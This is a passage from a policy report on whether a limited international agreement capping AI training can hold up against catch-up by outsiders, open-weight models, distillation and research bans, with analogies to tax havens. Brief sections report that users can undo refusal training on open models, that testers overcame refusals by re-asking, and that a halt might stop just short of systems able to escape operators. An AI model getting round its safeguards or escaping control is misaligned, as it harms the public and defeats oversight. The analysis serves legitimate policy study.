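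Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text. Its median across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and its weighted average was 60-fold. It forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from two to 200. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold, with an 80% interval from two to 50, though he suggested it could easily change. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold a year and is sometimes cited to support the older figure, but its estimate comes from the falling price of running open models, so it is weak evidence about the cost of training them.

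The estimates vary so much partly because developers differ in efficiency at any given time. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and scored almost the same, although Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute. Calculating the yearly gain from two badly chosen models can therefore give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold gain a year. Given this uncertainty, threefold a year is a cautious figure for planning, and nobody can rule out tenfold.

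### Whether the gains depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested where past algorithmic gains came from. They trained very small models with modern components removed and measured how much more compute those models needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed at that size by less than a factor of ten.

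The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saved proportionally more compute as models grew. Its predecessor needed about eight times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the larger models of 2023 and added the effect of a better balance between parameters and training text. Together, the transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the efficiency gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year at the frontier, but only perhaps 20-fold in a decade for tiny training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than hardware improved.

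Even a small state already gets most of the transformer's advantage if it can carry out a 10²⁴ FLOP run. The finding matters more for future gains. If past gains came largely from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, future gains should slow for anyone whose supply of chips stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise argues that the apparent improvement so far would have been much smaller without growing compute.

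Ho takes the argument seriously but has two doubts. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Models also improved a lot in the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

### A formula for catching up

Suppose that a state outside an agreement has only some of the compute that a certain capability takes today. Its shortfall is the compute required divided by the compute it has. Each year, better algorithms and additional chips divide the shortfall by some factor, the yearly gain, and the state catches up when the shortfall reaches 1:

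years to catch up = ln(shortfall) / ln(yearly gain)

A state might have only 1% of the compute it needs for a capability, such as 290 H100s when the capability takes 29,000. If efficiency triples every year and the state gets no more chips, it closes this 100-fold gap in ln(100) / ln(3), or 4.2, years. If its stock of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the computing power of AI chip sales has grown since 2024, its effective compute grows 3 × 2.5 = 7.5-fold a year and it closes the gap in 2.3 years. If the agreement freezes its chips and efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, it needs about 11 years.

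| Efficiency gain per year | Years with chips frozen | Years with chips growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 3.5 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 50-fold | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Freezing the chips adds almost eight years before others catch up if algorithms improve slowly, but only about seven months at Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain a year. A state with much less compute would also not take much longer to catch up. With frozen chips and a threefold yearly gain, a state with 0.1% of the compute would need 6.3 years, compared with 4.2 for a state with 1%. It could also save time by training for longer. Extending a run from 100 to 200 days halves the shortfall in compute, which is equivalent to more than seven months of algorithmic progress.

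The formula leaves out the time to build a site and learn the work, and it assumes that new methods reach everyone at once. It also treats the yearly gain as constant, although the gain has probably varied a lot.

The same arithmetic applies to the parties to the agreement. Finke points out that a cap on compute does not pause AI, because data and algorithms keep improving. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after 4.2 years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match what took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² after 4.2 years. Three H100s can complete a run of that size in 100 days. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, but inspectors could hardly find every group of three chips.

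### Old capabilities and new ones

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of better algorithms. The access effect is that more people can afford a capability that already exists. The performance effect is that everyone can do more with the compute they have, so those with the most compute reach new capabilities first.

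The performance effect is somewhat reassuring as long as leaders keep advancing. Suppose their training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for a combined 15-fold. An outsider that starts with 1% of their compute and improves 7.5-fold a year reaches the leaders' starting level after 2.3 years, but by then the leaders are almost 500 times beyond it. In the meantime, they could have used their systems to repair the software that an attacker's model would target, or to prepare vaccines.

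Stronger models elsewhere protect people only if defense is possible. Ho describes a case in which models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, and soon afterwards novices have enough compute to train such models themselves. A stronger model elsewhere would then help only if it could stop the pathogen or limit its spread.

This reassurance also ends once an agreement stops the leaders. If they halt just below the level at which a system could escape its operators, every improvement in algorithms brings outsiders closer to that level. In a report on Chinese AI, CNAS (2026) argues that risk assessments should consider what systems can do and not only how far behind they are. For a halt at a fixed level, all that matters is how close outsiders' systems are to that level. The parties can still use the delay to build defenses, but the defenses have to be ready by the time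 the first outsider reaches it.

### How far behind China is

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long a Chinese model takes to match each American score.

The most careful measurements from 2026 come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It estimated the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together, a technique from school testing. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because the agency chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that no developer could have trained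 for.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. The Chinese model, released in June 2026, performed about as well as an American model released some six months earlier, and in hacking tests it matched a model released four months earlier. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, rivaled top American models on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models in preliminary hacking tests.

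News reports often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% by October. These figures don't show how many months behind China is, because easy tests make models look alike. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one mathematics test, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private programming test.

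The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag may have been up to nine months in late November and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. Most of the evidence fits a lag of four to nine months, depending on the task.

If the leader in a race stopped, a follower growing more slowly would need somewhat longer than its current lag to catch up. At the growth rates above, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about ten months behind, because leaders growing 15-fold a year were at its level ten months ago. If they stopped, the follower, growing 7.5-fold a year, would need almost 14 months to reach them. An American pause might therefore gain a little more than the six months that Scher and colleagues expect.

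### The next country after China

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 measurement of how far the next country lags behind China. Several countries could be third. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Japanese models, like Chinese ones, had approached the frontier faster than Western intelligence agencies expected. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) named developers in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

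Older data give a rough idea of how far behind France was. On Epoch AI's index, Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, while DeepSeek-R1 had scored 139.3 in January. France was therefore at least three and a half months behind China. An American model had scored 134.1 in October 2024, which puts France about half a year behind the United States. But Mistral's score is uncertain, and the bottom of its range is close to GPT-4's score from March 2023, which would put France more than two years behind the United States.

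### Testing the "couple of years"

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up "in a couple of years". They give no calculation for this, but we can check it with the formula.

Grok 4 took about 45 times as much compute as Metabrain, the model that Saudi Arabia's Aramco trained. If Saudi Arabia's computing power for such runs grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the country would match Grok 4 in 1.9 years. With no new chips, it would need 3.5 years if efficiency tripled each year, 1.7 years if it rose tenfold and more than nine years if it rose 1.5-fold. Under the first scenario, matching a newer frontier model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take 2.4 years.

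So "a couple of years" is reasonable if the parties keep selling chips, or if algorithms improve as fast as Ho thinks. It is too short if the supply of chips stops and progress in algorithms slows. It may be too long for Malaysia, which already has enough chips on its territory.

If a dangerous system needs 100 times as much compute as Grok 4 at today's efficiency, the Saudi shortfall rises to a factor of 4,500. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, catching up then takes 4.2 years with a growing stock of chips and 7.7 years with a fixed one. The last stretch would also be harder, because an outsider could no longer copy what the leaders had done.

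### Secrecy and copying

Leading developers already publish less than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, according to Fudan University's summary of the index.

Secrecy seems to delay rivals by months rather than years. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead and others work out how it did so. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months. It also reports that several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, partly because its release showed that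 the approach worked.

Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is known as distillation. Ho thinks this reduces the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Smaller copies perform much worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The parties could make distillation harder by keeping their best models private or selling them only to approved customers. But distillation mainly helps a follower approach the level of the model it copies, so if the parties have stopped at a safe level, it would not by itself take an outsider past that level.

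### Banning research and isolating outsiders

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, because otherwise new algorithms would gradually undo the cap. If this slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the state in the example, with 1% of the compute and no new chips, would need 11 years to catch up instead of 4.2.

However, a ban can't make people forget what they already know. Suppose the outsider's methods are two years out of date when the ban begins. Adopting what the leaders know gains it a factor of nine, which shrinks its shortfall from 100-fold to 11-fold. It then needs only about six more years at 1.5-fold a year, plus the time to learn the newer methods. A ban on new algorithms would also fail to stop much of the progress if, as Ho suspects, most of it comes from data. The parties would have to decide whether writing better practice problems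 for a model counts as forbidden research.

A cap on compute would slow research even without a ban on the research itself. Gundlach and colleagues note that an idea that helps only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers without many chips may never discover its value. AI companies spend more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs. Most of the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute.

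Isolation would add to this effect, because an outsider without foreign chips, models or colleagues would have to make most discoveries itself. Ho doubts that developers with little compute innovate faster overall, though scarcity can make people inventive. DeepSeek developed several efficient methods with far less compute than its American rivals, but it could read foreign papers and study foreign models.

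The number of parties matters most for limits on research. A paper published in Brazil can help any project in the world, while a chip in Brazil helps a project in Russia only if someone ships it or rents it out. A research ban that covered only the United States and China would leave Indian, Canadian and European scientists free to publish work that anyone still training models could use.

### AI systems that do AI research

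AI systems could themselves speed up the search for better algorithms. An early sign comes from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors completed a very demanding piece of code on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

How far this goes depends on what economists call returns to research. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, each improvement helps produce the next one faster, and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles efficiency, the acceleration fades. Published estimates include both cases. Ho expects a shortage of training compute to slow progress, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. At that rate, a state with 1% of the necessary compute would catch up in less than five months without adding any chips. In a July 2026 report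 for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell says progress might also be slowed because even millions of automated researchers have to divide up their work and combine the results.

Automated research probably favors the leaders during a race, because they can run more copies of better systems, but during a halt it favors whoever keeps going. The parties to the halt would have banned automated research at home, while an outsider could use any capable model it already had. The outsider would still need chips to run the model and test new ideas, so a freeze on chips would slow automated research too. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before any system can automate AI research. If the parties stopped only after releasing such a system, outsiders might already be able to improve their algorithms much faster than threefold a year.

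## Whether downloadable models move the problem from training to use

A state or group that can't train a powerful model may not need to, because some developers release their models' parameters, also called weights, for free. Anyone can then download the model, run it, copy it or train it further. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, the parameters fill 3 terabytes, which takes under three days to download on an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection.

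People who doubt that a small agreement can work also point to downloadable models. A developer trains a model once, in one place, so a limit on training needs only the few states where that happens. Once people can download the model, they can misuse it in any country, so a limit on use would need nearly every state. This argument assumes that downloadable models are good enough to be dangerous, that they run on few chips, that users can remove their safeguards, and that authorities can't control use at the data centers.

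### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private. In most recent measurements, the best open models trail them by three to seven months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Launch-day figures therefore make open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can finish. Developers may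 have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

Open models are somewhat further behind at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them against older closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model.

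A downloadable model reached one milestone sooner than these averages suggest. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, completed the same attack in July. UK AISI and CAISI found that it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

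### How many chips it takes to run one

The minimum number of chips needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 38 of them at one byte per parameter, or about 48 with room for working data. Compressing each parameter to half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality, reduces the 48 to about 24. At $500,000 for 16 chips, 24 chips cost $750,000 and 48 cost $1.5 million.

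Kimi K2.5, a one-trillion-parameter model from January 2026, can run on 8 to 16 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 1,700 H100s 100 days. Training it at that pace requires at least 100 times as many chips as running it.

Most users don't buy chips, because hosting companies run open models and charge by the token. At the developers' list prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison.

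The argument is right that inspectors who would struggle to find the 290 chips needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run have little chance of finding 24 chips.

### What large-scale use still needs

However, a few dozen chips can't serve many users. Amazon Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. An attack attempt of 100 million tokens therefore takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or nearly eight hours of one H100's time. Sixteen H100s could hold the model and in theory make about 50 such attempts a day, though fewer in practice.

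Commercial use is far larger. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that a single hosting company, Fireworks, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day. Running all of them through a model like Ergo would take about 127,000 H100s. Fireworks may need far fewer, because many requests go to smaller models or reuse earlier computation, but no company could hide a business of that size from its own government.

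Even when models can be downloaded, large-scale use, such as replacing much of a country's office staff, still depends on data centers that governments can regulate. Developers can also set terms for big hosting companies by contract. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires some of them to sign a separate agreement but doesn't require one for internal use.

A criminal gang or a small group designing a weapon needs much less computing power. One attack attempt would be about 1/400,000 of Fireworks' daily traffic, and on private machines no hosting company could notice it. A treaty signed by nearly every state wouldn't solve this. Hacking is already a crime in most countries, and the police still can't find everyone who does it. If more states joined, the police could make arrests in more places and careless hosting companies would have fewer places to set up, which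 would help but fall far short of control.

### Whether safeguards survive

The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers, filter dangerous requests and ban accounts. None of this works once people run a model on their own machines. The main safeguard left is training the model to refuse harmful requests, and AISI finds that people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. CAISI (2026) warns that users who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards even if no prompt can defeat them.

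Testers have seldom needed to alter a model to get past its safeguards. AISI overcame DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These results show that the safeguards were weak to begin with, so they offer little evidence of how long a strong one would last.

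Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced that ability, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Restoring a missing skill should be harder than removing a refusal, because someone has to teach the model again. But further training costs much less than building a model from nothing, so reducing the skill hinders amateurs more than it hinders a state's hackers.

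### Who releases the weights, and when

A treaty cannot recall a downloadable model released before the treaty takes effect. If every member of the United Nations had joined a treaty that took effect on December 3, 2026, anyone who had already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro could have kept it.

They could also have improved it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, and by Raschka's measure it was 64 days behind the closed frontier at its release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. An outsider that starts from a downloaded model skips the most expensive part of the work, so it needs fewer chips than the estimates for a full training run suggest. A treaty could count the original training toward the cap when someone trains a downloaded model further, but that rule would bind only the parties. The main remedy is for the few states with leading developers to restrict releases early, perhaps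 before they agree on anything else.

A party could also allow a release while the limit is in force, which may be legal if the treaty caps only training. The leading open models of late 2025 and January 2026 for which Epoch AI gives estimates took roughly 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have permitted all of them, while a cap of 10²⁴ would have forbidden them. Kimi K2.5, one of these models, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4, which took about 86 times as much compute. The parties could prevent such releases with a rule on releases, without adding members. New members wouldn't help much either if someone stole a closed model's weights from a party's developer and posted them online.

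Wider membership in an agreement would directly prevent only releases from states that haven't joined. Such a release adds to the danger only if the model is better at something harmful than every model already public. The best open models now come from China, and American ones are about three months behind. An agreement between those two countries that covered releases would therefore stop most of the releases that now improve on the best open models.

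But a single state outside the agreement could do great damage if it trained a model more capable than any already public and gave it away. The parties could watch and put pressure on one government or company, but after a release they would have to worry about everyone with a few dozen chips. Open weights therefore make it more important to bring the 20 or so states that might host such training into the agreement, or to block the training there. They add much less to the case for recruiting the other 170, most of which could download a model but not produce a better one.

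### Copying a model through its answers

Capability can also spread from a model whose weights stay private. In distillation, a follower trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which it can get with only an account at the company that sells access. If the answers include worked steps, the new model can learn the method as well as the result.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. The accusation came during a technology dispute and isn't proof, but the test results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are consistent with it. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in general ability, but it never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. The public versions of the American models have safeguards that block many such requests,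 so someone copying their answers would learn little about exploits. Kimi K3's weakness at exploits could equally be due to Moonshot having less good training material on hacking.

Developers of closed models can watch for accounts that send a suspicious number of questions and cut them off. Few governments regulate those developers, so this too favors a small agreement, though people can get around the monitoring by using illegal resellers. If the stronger model is open, nobody can cut off access to it. A developer in any country can run Kimi K3.1 Pro and train on as many of its answers as it can afford to generate.

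### Attacks with cheap open models

The clearest evidence of harm through use comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which on November 24, 2026, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that lets an AI model search a network for weaknesses and exploit them with little human help. Security teams originally developed such tools to test their own defenses. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

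The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to models that run on someone else's machines. The NCSC's wording doesn't show how many attacks relied on open models, and some would have happened even if no developer had released weights.

The NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and involved no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already have had. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks show how quickly people put open models to bad use, but their harm adds up across many attackers, so they don't support the claim that one release ends in catastrophe.

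### Preparing defenses while capability spreads

If the NCSC is right, stopping the spread of models may matter less than preparing for it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model equally good at finding them.

Some of this is already happening. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project behind Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Britain is also developing Cyber Shield, a plan to use AI agents for national defense, according to ICAEW, an accountants' institute.

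A repair protects only those who install it, though, and many organizations take longer than four to seven months to replace old software. Horne complained of weaknesses that people had "tolerated for far too long". Attackers can also run an AI agent on someone else's network and accept some failures, but a hospital can't risk a defensive agent shutting down the wrong machine. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defenses aren't mature enough to rely on.

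Security practices that are good enough against today's tools may also be too weak against the next ones. AISI has built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their hacking safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models catch up in the usual four to seven months, attackers could have a similar tool by mid-2027. AISI cautions that its measurements of this lag don't predict whether open models will repeat jumps this large.

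A treaty could give defenders more time to prepare. If the parties stopped training stronger models and stopped releasing weights, their existing closed models would stay ahead of any public model until an outsider caught up, and defenders could use them until then. The delay would help most with software and less against a pathogen, because a new vaccine takes much longer to test, manufacture and distribute than a software update.

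### States that cannot train their own

A ban on releases would also do harm, much of it to states with no frontier developers. An open model lets a government keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to local needs and keep using it even if the developer withdraws it or raises prices. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium has trained and released a national model. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

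The speech models and the farmers' tool are small, so a treaty that restricted only releases near the frontier would not affect them. It would affect a ministry that wants to run one of the best models for programming or translation on its own servers. The parties could offer the ministry network access to a closed model, perhaps at a low price, but the ministry would then depend on a foreign company and that company's government. States that lose this option and get no secure access in return have less reason to help the parties find hidden chips or prosecute people who misuse the models already in circulation.

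## What tax havens, flags of convenience and offshore finance show

People and companies were moving money to permissive states and registering ships there long before they could move AI training. Governments have tried to stop tax evasion, unsafe shipping and money laundering through agreements that differ widely in how many states take part, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Bank secrecy and the treaties of 2009

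A French household that saves with a French bank can't hide the interest from the tax office, because the bank reports it. For a long time Swiss banks reported nothing to France, so the tax office had to rely on households to declare the interest they earned there. By one estimate, tax havens held about 8% of the world's household financial wealth in 2008, or around $6 trillion.

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

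The treaties had two weaknesses. First, a tax office could ask only about a specific person it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties from 2006 to 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Second, a haven with twelve treaties could still keep secrets from most of the world. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens and so did not help anyone collect tax.

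Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested the treaties' effect using confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements on how much each country's residents had deposited in each of 13 havens, for every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries and havens that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that didn't. They allowed for lasting differences between pairs and for worldwide changes such as the financial crisis.

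A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%, but companies that weren't evading personal taxes had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned about half of the money, as the available evidence suggests, they cut their deposits by about 22%.

Depositors seem to have brought little of this money home. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, rose 60% between 2007 and 2011, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell 15%.

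Deposits that banks hold with one another have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and they did not change in response to the treaties, so some other trend is less likely to explain the results. The movement between havens is less certain than the 11% fall, because Johannesen and Zucman could no longer detect it once they allowed for all year-to-year changes in each country and each haven.

### Why the last haven costs the most

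*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) explains why closing havens one at a time gets harder. In the model, two havens sell secrecy for a fee, and a high-tax country can pay them to stop.

In the simplest case, there are two havens and investors see no difference between them. Suppose investors want to hide money on which they would owe $2 billion in tax. While both havens are open, each undercuts the other until the fee they charge is close to zero. If one closes, the other can charge almost the full $2 billion, because investors have nowhere else to go. A country that pays the havens to close one after the other therefore pays almost nothing for the first and about $2 billion for the second.

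The country can avoid this by offering to pay both havens only if both close. Neither can then hope to become the only one left, so in this simple case both will agree to close for almost nothing. Closing just one is worse for the country than closing neither, because its residents then pay high fees abroad and it collects no extra tax from them. If the country has to close the havens one at a time, Elsayyad and Konrad advise starting with the one that has the most loyal clients. They note that the treaties of the time mostly involved smaller havens.

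A state that hosts foreign AI developers could likewise demand more for joining an agreement as other hosts joined. The parties could respond by offering a group of possible hosts benefits, such as aid or access to AI services, only if all of them joined. A host that refused would gain little, because its competitors would remain open to foreign developers too.

But the model assumes that havens want fees. A government that wants frontier AI for its own army isn't competing for clients, and its refusal would cancel the offer for everyone else. The parties would do better to deal with such a government separately.

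### Automatic reporting

In 2014 governments agreed on a stronger system, the Common Reporting Standard, and began to apply it in 2016. Banks identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report the balances and income to their own tax office. That office passes the information to the owners' home countries every year, even if nobody suspects the owners of evading tax. By 2025, 125 tax administrations were taking part, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello 2026), a review by the EU Tax Observatory, a research center in Paris.

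The new system has worked much better. Before the reforms, tax offices did not know about more than 90% of offshore financial wealth. In Denmark, automatic reporting may have closed about 70% of the gap. Most of the money stayed offshore, but the tax office now knew about it.

Agustín Bénétrix, Lorenz Emter and Martin Schmitz studied bank deposits again, this time with separate figures for households, and Economic Policy's *Tackling tax evasion* summarizes their results. Household deposits in havens fell by 28.5% when countries signed up to automatic exchange of information. This effect lasted, whereas the effect of the earlier treaties had faded. In the havens with detailed figures, households still moved some money to havens that had not signed up.

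Other people found ways around the rules without leaving the countries that took part. Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which the standard doesn't cover. Some people bought citizenship in another country so that their bank would report to the wrong government. Tax havens still report about 40% less wealth than they are estimated to hold.

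Enforcement matters as much as membership. The money that owners brought home rose by up to 73% where havens enforced the standard strictly, but researchers found no response where enforcement was weak.

A tax office also has to use the information it receives. *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, describes many taxpayers who still don't declare their foreign income, presumably because nobody systematically compares their tax returns with the bank reports. According to the same centre's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, the gain in revenue appears to be modest even in Denmark, because most of the people who began to declare foreign income had little of it.

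The United States, the world's largest financial center, has never joined the standard. Its own law requires foreign banks to report on their American customers and puts a 30% tax on many American payments to banks that refuse. It therefore gets reports from banks in over a hundred countries without sharing everything that countries in the standard share with one another.

### A minimum tax that reaches outsiders

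Companies use tax havens by recording profits in countries with low taxes. In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million.

Suppose that a group records €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The group then owes another €10 million to reach the minimum (ignoring an allowance for local staff and buildings). Three rules decide who collects it:

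1. The haven can collect the €10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the state where the parent company is based can collect it.
3. If that state doesn't either, other participating states where the group operates can collect it.

A haven that stays outside can therefore no longer save the company any money, and only gives up €10 million that other governments will collect. This removes the reward for being the last haven, at least for large companies. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (Haufler and Kato, 2024) points out that countries can still set lower rates for firms below the threshold.

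The United States never adopted these rules, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the third rule to American companies. Congress dropped the idea after the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed that June to exempt American corporate groups from the second and third rules. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the stated reason was that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits enough.

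On January 5, 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the wider negotiations turned that deal into detailed rules. The OECD (2026), the organization of mostly rich countries that hosts the talks, called the agreement a landmark. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains that the exemption applies to financial years from 2026 on and that only the United States qualifies so far. China, India and Brazil may ask for the same treatment.

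Subsidiaries of American groups still have to pay a haven's own top-up tax if the haven has one. But if the group in the example is American and the haven chooses not to collect the €10 million, no other participant can collect it. Only the American tax on foreign profits applies. A haven that wants American business therefore again has a reason to stay out. The participants plan to review the effects by 2029.

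For AI, the original rules are a useful model of how parties can take away an outsider's advantage without its consent. This works on small states, but the exemption shows that it may not work on the United States.

### Open registries and port inspections

The state that registers a merchant ship is responsible for its safety and working conditions. Open registries accept foreign-owned ships. Owners choose them to save on taxes, wages and paperwork, which is why critics speak of "flags of convenience".

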